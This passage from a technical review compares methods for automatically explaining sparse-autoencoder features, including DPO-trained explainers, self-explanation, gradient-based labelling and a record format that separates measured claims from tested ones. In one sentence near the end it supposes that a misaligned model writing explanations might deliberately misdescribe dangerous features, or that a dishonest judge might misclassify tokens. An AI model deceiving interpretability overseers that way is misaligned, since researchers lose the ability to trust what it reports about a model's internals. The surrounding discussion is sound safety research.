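s(e) = max a(t), over the four texts t written from explanation e

For each feature, the program pairs the best candidate with a strong but lower-scoring one, usually the best of those that scored at least 15% lower. Direct preference optimisation, a standard training method, then makes the explainer more likely to produce the better candidate relative to the other. A second round repeats the process with candidates from the improved explainer. For models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, training takes about an hour per stage on one graphics card, and producing and scoring the candidates takes three to four hours per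 round.

The table gives results for 300 unseen features in layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B. Generative accuracy is similar to SAGE's measure, and the other two columns show pass rates on Gur-Arieh and colleagues' input and output tests.

| Explanation | Generative accuracy | Input test | Output test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia, default | 33.9% | 49.0% | 69.3% |
| Neuronpedia, GPT-5 | 54.5% | 63.3% | 70.0% |
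| SAEExplainer | 58.4% | 68.0% | 76.0% |

SAEExplainer had the best generative accuracy in all six combinations of model and layer, and the best result on each of the other two tests in five of them. Its explanations also overlapped less than Neuronpedia's default ones. Of the tenth of feature pairs whose directions differed most, 3.7% had explanations among the most similar tenth with SAEExplainer, compared with 15.9% with Neuronpedia's defaults.

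### Learning from existing explanations

Meng, Guo and colleagues (*SAEVerbalizer*, 2026) also trained a model to describe a feature from its direction, but they did not test the descriptions on the network. They judged the descriptions by their agreement with existing explanations, so they first checked how good those explanations were. They inspected 200 random features in an SAE for Gemma 3 27B. For 155 of them, the top excerpts had no coherent pattern. Neuronpedia's explanation was accurate for 23 of the other 45, or 11.5% of all 200 features.

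A language model therefore filtered the training data, keeping features with consistent excerpts and a specific explanation that fitted them. After training on 48,000 pairs of features and explanations, the best version's explanations matched Neuronpedia's for 52% to 56% of unseen features drawn from the whole SAE, compared with less than 2% before training. These test features had also passed the filter, so the figures apply only to the minority of features that are easy to explain. Unlike WeightLens, the trained model writes a phrase for any direction it receives, so its output doesn't show when a feature is difficult to explain.

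Agreement is also a loose standard, because the judge accepts two explanations if one is a broader or narrower version of the other, or if they are "directly associated". By that rule "animal" agrees with "dog", though precision and recall measure that very difference. The older explanation is not always better, either. For a feature whose strongest token was consistently "forever", Neuronpedia's explanation was "lasting, enduring, eternal states" and the trained model's was "forever". Meng and colleagues acknowledge that agreement does not establish correctness.

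A model can sometimes explain features better than the explanations it was trained on. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on Neuronpedia's explanations of the model's own features. On unseen features, the trained model's explanations had an average simulation score of 0.451, compared with 0.433 for Neuronpedia's. Random mistakes in individual explanations probably cancel out over many training examples, but mistakes that most explanations share would not.

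Li and colleagues also examined 100 explanations that a judge had scored zero for similarity to Neuronpedia's. Neuronpedia's explanation was at fault in 43.5% of cases and the judge in 11%. Another 18% concerned features that fire too rarely to describe well, and only about 27% were plain errors by the trained model. One feature fires on phrases such as "rather than". Neuronpedia had described it as technical terms for computation, and the trained model described it as comparisons and contrasts.

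The study mainly tested whether a model explains itself better than another model can. On similarity to Neuronpedia's explanations, Llama 3.1 8B scored 76.2 out of 100 when explaining its own features, and Qwen3-8B scored 70.3 when explaining Llama's. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B scored 63.9, or 74.1 when it started with a projection that matched its internal states to the smaller model's. But Llama 3 8B, a close relative of Llama 3.1 8B, scored 77.0. The advantage therefore seems to come from having similar internal states rather than from being the same model.

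Li and colleagues used a firmer standard in two other tasks, checking the explainer's answers against measured experimental results. In one, the explainer predicted how a model's answer would change if part of its internal state came from a different prompt. In the other, it predicted the model's answer to a multiple-choice question after a hint was removed. Qwen3-8B, trained on its own results, was exactly right 64% of the time on the first task and 83% on the second. Llama, trained on the same results, was right 54% and 58% of the time, and untrained Qwen 5% and 9%. Poor labels cannot mislead the explainer in these tasks, but each answer concerns a single prompt rather than a feature's general role. Li and colleagues still advise checking such explanations with more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

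### Better explanations or only better scores

Suppose the "don't stop" feature has an activation of 9 on "stop" after "don't" and 7 after "won't" (the numbers are invented). Texts written from the correct explanation use each phrase half the time, so their mean activation is 8. Texts written from the explanation "'stop' after 'don't'" have a mean of 9. LINE's score would be higher for the explanation that leaves out "won't". SAEExplainer's score uses the maximum activation, so it would probably be the same for both. Like other generation tests, neither score penalises an explanation for being too narrow.

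SAEExplainer's results show signs of this. When the researchers raised the number of candidates per feature from two to ten, generative accuracy rose but the output score fell. They concluded that optimising for the highest activation narrows an explanation's meaning. The method can also produce text unlike anything in the record. For a feature about the programming language Dart, one generated sentence combined a file name, a library, a class and two other technical terms. Its activation reached 135.5, compared with a stored maximum of 80.6. This confirms that the explanation identifies real triggers, but not that it describes the feature's usual behaviour.

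The best evidence of a real improvement comes from a test with three human annotators. They saw an explanation and two texts on similar subjects, and chose the text that activated the feature. On average, they were right on 43.7 of 50 features with SAEExplainer's explanations, 40.7 with Claude's, 37.3 with GPT-5's and 31.0 with Neuronpedia's default ones. Guessing would give 25. The annotators played no part in the training, so the gain isn't just a better fit to the training score. But the correct text always had a high activation, so the test could not show whether an explanation missed texts that activate the feature weakly.

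Training on activations therefore seems to make explanations more precise, but its effect on recall is largely unknown. Penalizing explanations for missing passages that activate the neuron or feature would address this gap. The training score also has to be repeatable, but several common scores are not. Without a repeatable score, the preferred explanation may have scored higher by chance.

### Labels that no model writes

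In all of these methods, a language model still writes the explanation. *Automated Feature Labeling with Token-Space Gradient Descent* (Schulz and Fallows, 2025) uses one only as a judge. Llama 3 8B reads a text and answers whether a particular word in it is an example of a concept. A program fills in the concept's name by optimisation.

The program starts with a list of numbers v, one for each token in the vocabulary, and turns it into probabilities p. It then puts a weighted average of the token embeddings in the blank:

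p = softmax(v), e = E p

Here E is the model's table of embeddings. At first the label is a blend of many tokens. Gradient descent changes v step by step to reduce this loss:

L = −(1/n) Σ [f_t log m_t + (1 − f_t) log(1 − m_t)] + λ₁ (−Σ p_i log p_i) + λ₂ Σ p_i log(p_i / q_i)

In the first term, f_t is 1 if the feature fires on token t and 0 otherwise, and m_t is the judge's probability that the token fits the label. This term is small when the label predicts the feature's firing. The second term is small when nearly all the probability is on one token, which lets a person read the result. The third penalises tokens that are unlikely in their position under q, the language model's predicted distribution there.

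For an artificial feature that fires on animals, the label settled on "animal" after about 500 steps. A feature for numbers produced "number", and one for Chinese text produced the Chinese word for "Chinese", although the prompt was in English. A feature for mammals produced "mamm", which a reader has to complete.

The mammal feature had earlier been mislabelled "animal" because the training text contained few animals other than mammals, so there was little evidence that the label was too broad. This failure resembles the problems with simulation scoring, and adding more non-mammal animals to the text fixed it. A feature for palindromes failed altogether because the judge couldn't recognise palindromes even when it had the right label.

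So far the method produces only single-token labels. Schulz and Fallows tested it on artificial features that were either on or off, and adjusted the settings for each feature. Running a separate optimisation for every feature is also slow. They think the method could still be useful in safety research, since a misaligned model that writes explanations might deliberately describe dangerous features badly. Optimisation prevents this, but a dishonest judge could still misclassify tokens. Its errors might be easier to catch, since each is a yes-or-no answer about a particular word.

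### A combined record

Measured slots and free text can also share one record if readers can tell which claims have evidence behind them. The example below describes the "don't stop" feature. Its format is not an existing standard, and its numbers are invented. "Measured" means a program computed the value from stored text or weights. "Tested" means someone used the claim to make a prediction about new inputs or steering, and the prediction was checked. Everything else is "untested".

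The free-text summary reads:

> Fires on "stop" directly after "don't" or "won't". Makes "anymore" and "nor" more likely. May help the model keep an encouraging tone.

| Claim | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest on "stop" (20 of 20), after "don't" (12) or "won't" (8) | Measured | Top excerpts from 10 million tokens of web text |
| Fires on 0.01% of tokens | Measured | 1,000 activations in the same text |
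| Promotes "anymore" and "nor" | Measured | Estimate from the weights |
| Fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | Tested: held | Fired in 29 of 30 new sentences |
| Silent after other negatives | Tested: held | Silent in 10 sentences with "never stop" and 10 with "can't stop" |
| Covers most of the feature's firing | Tested: held | Covers 47 of 50 activations sampled from the whole range |
| Makes "anymore" and "nor" more likely | Tested: held | Both logits rose on 28 of 30 prompts when steering raised the feature |
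| Expresses determination to carry on | Tested: failed | Fired just as strongly on "the rain won't stop" |
| Helps keep an encouraging tone | Untested | Nobody has measured tone |

The promoted tokens appear twice, once as an estimate and once as a test result. The failed claim stays in the table so that another explainer doesn't propose it again, but it doesn't appear in the summary. The claim about tone is marked as a hypothesis, as Šekrst and Geld recommend for claims about what an internal state does.

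The counts matter as much as the status. If a feature fired on a tenth of sentences containing "never stop", there would still be about a 35% chance that it fired on none of ten such sentences (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). Ten sentences without a firing rule out only rates above about 26% at the usual 95% level.

A language model could write the summary and propose the tests, as in SAGE, while a program fills in the measurements. For this feature, the program could also check nearly every tested claim, because the summary names exact words. If the summary named a category instead, such as adjectives for expertise, a person or a model would first have to decide which words belong to it, and the record should name that person or model.
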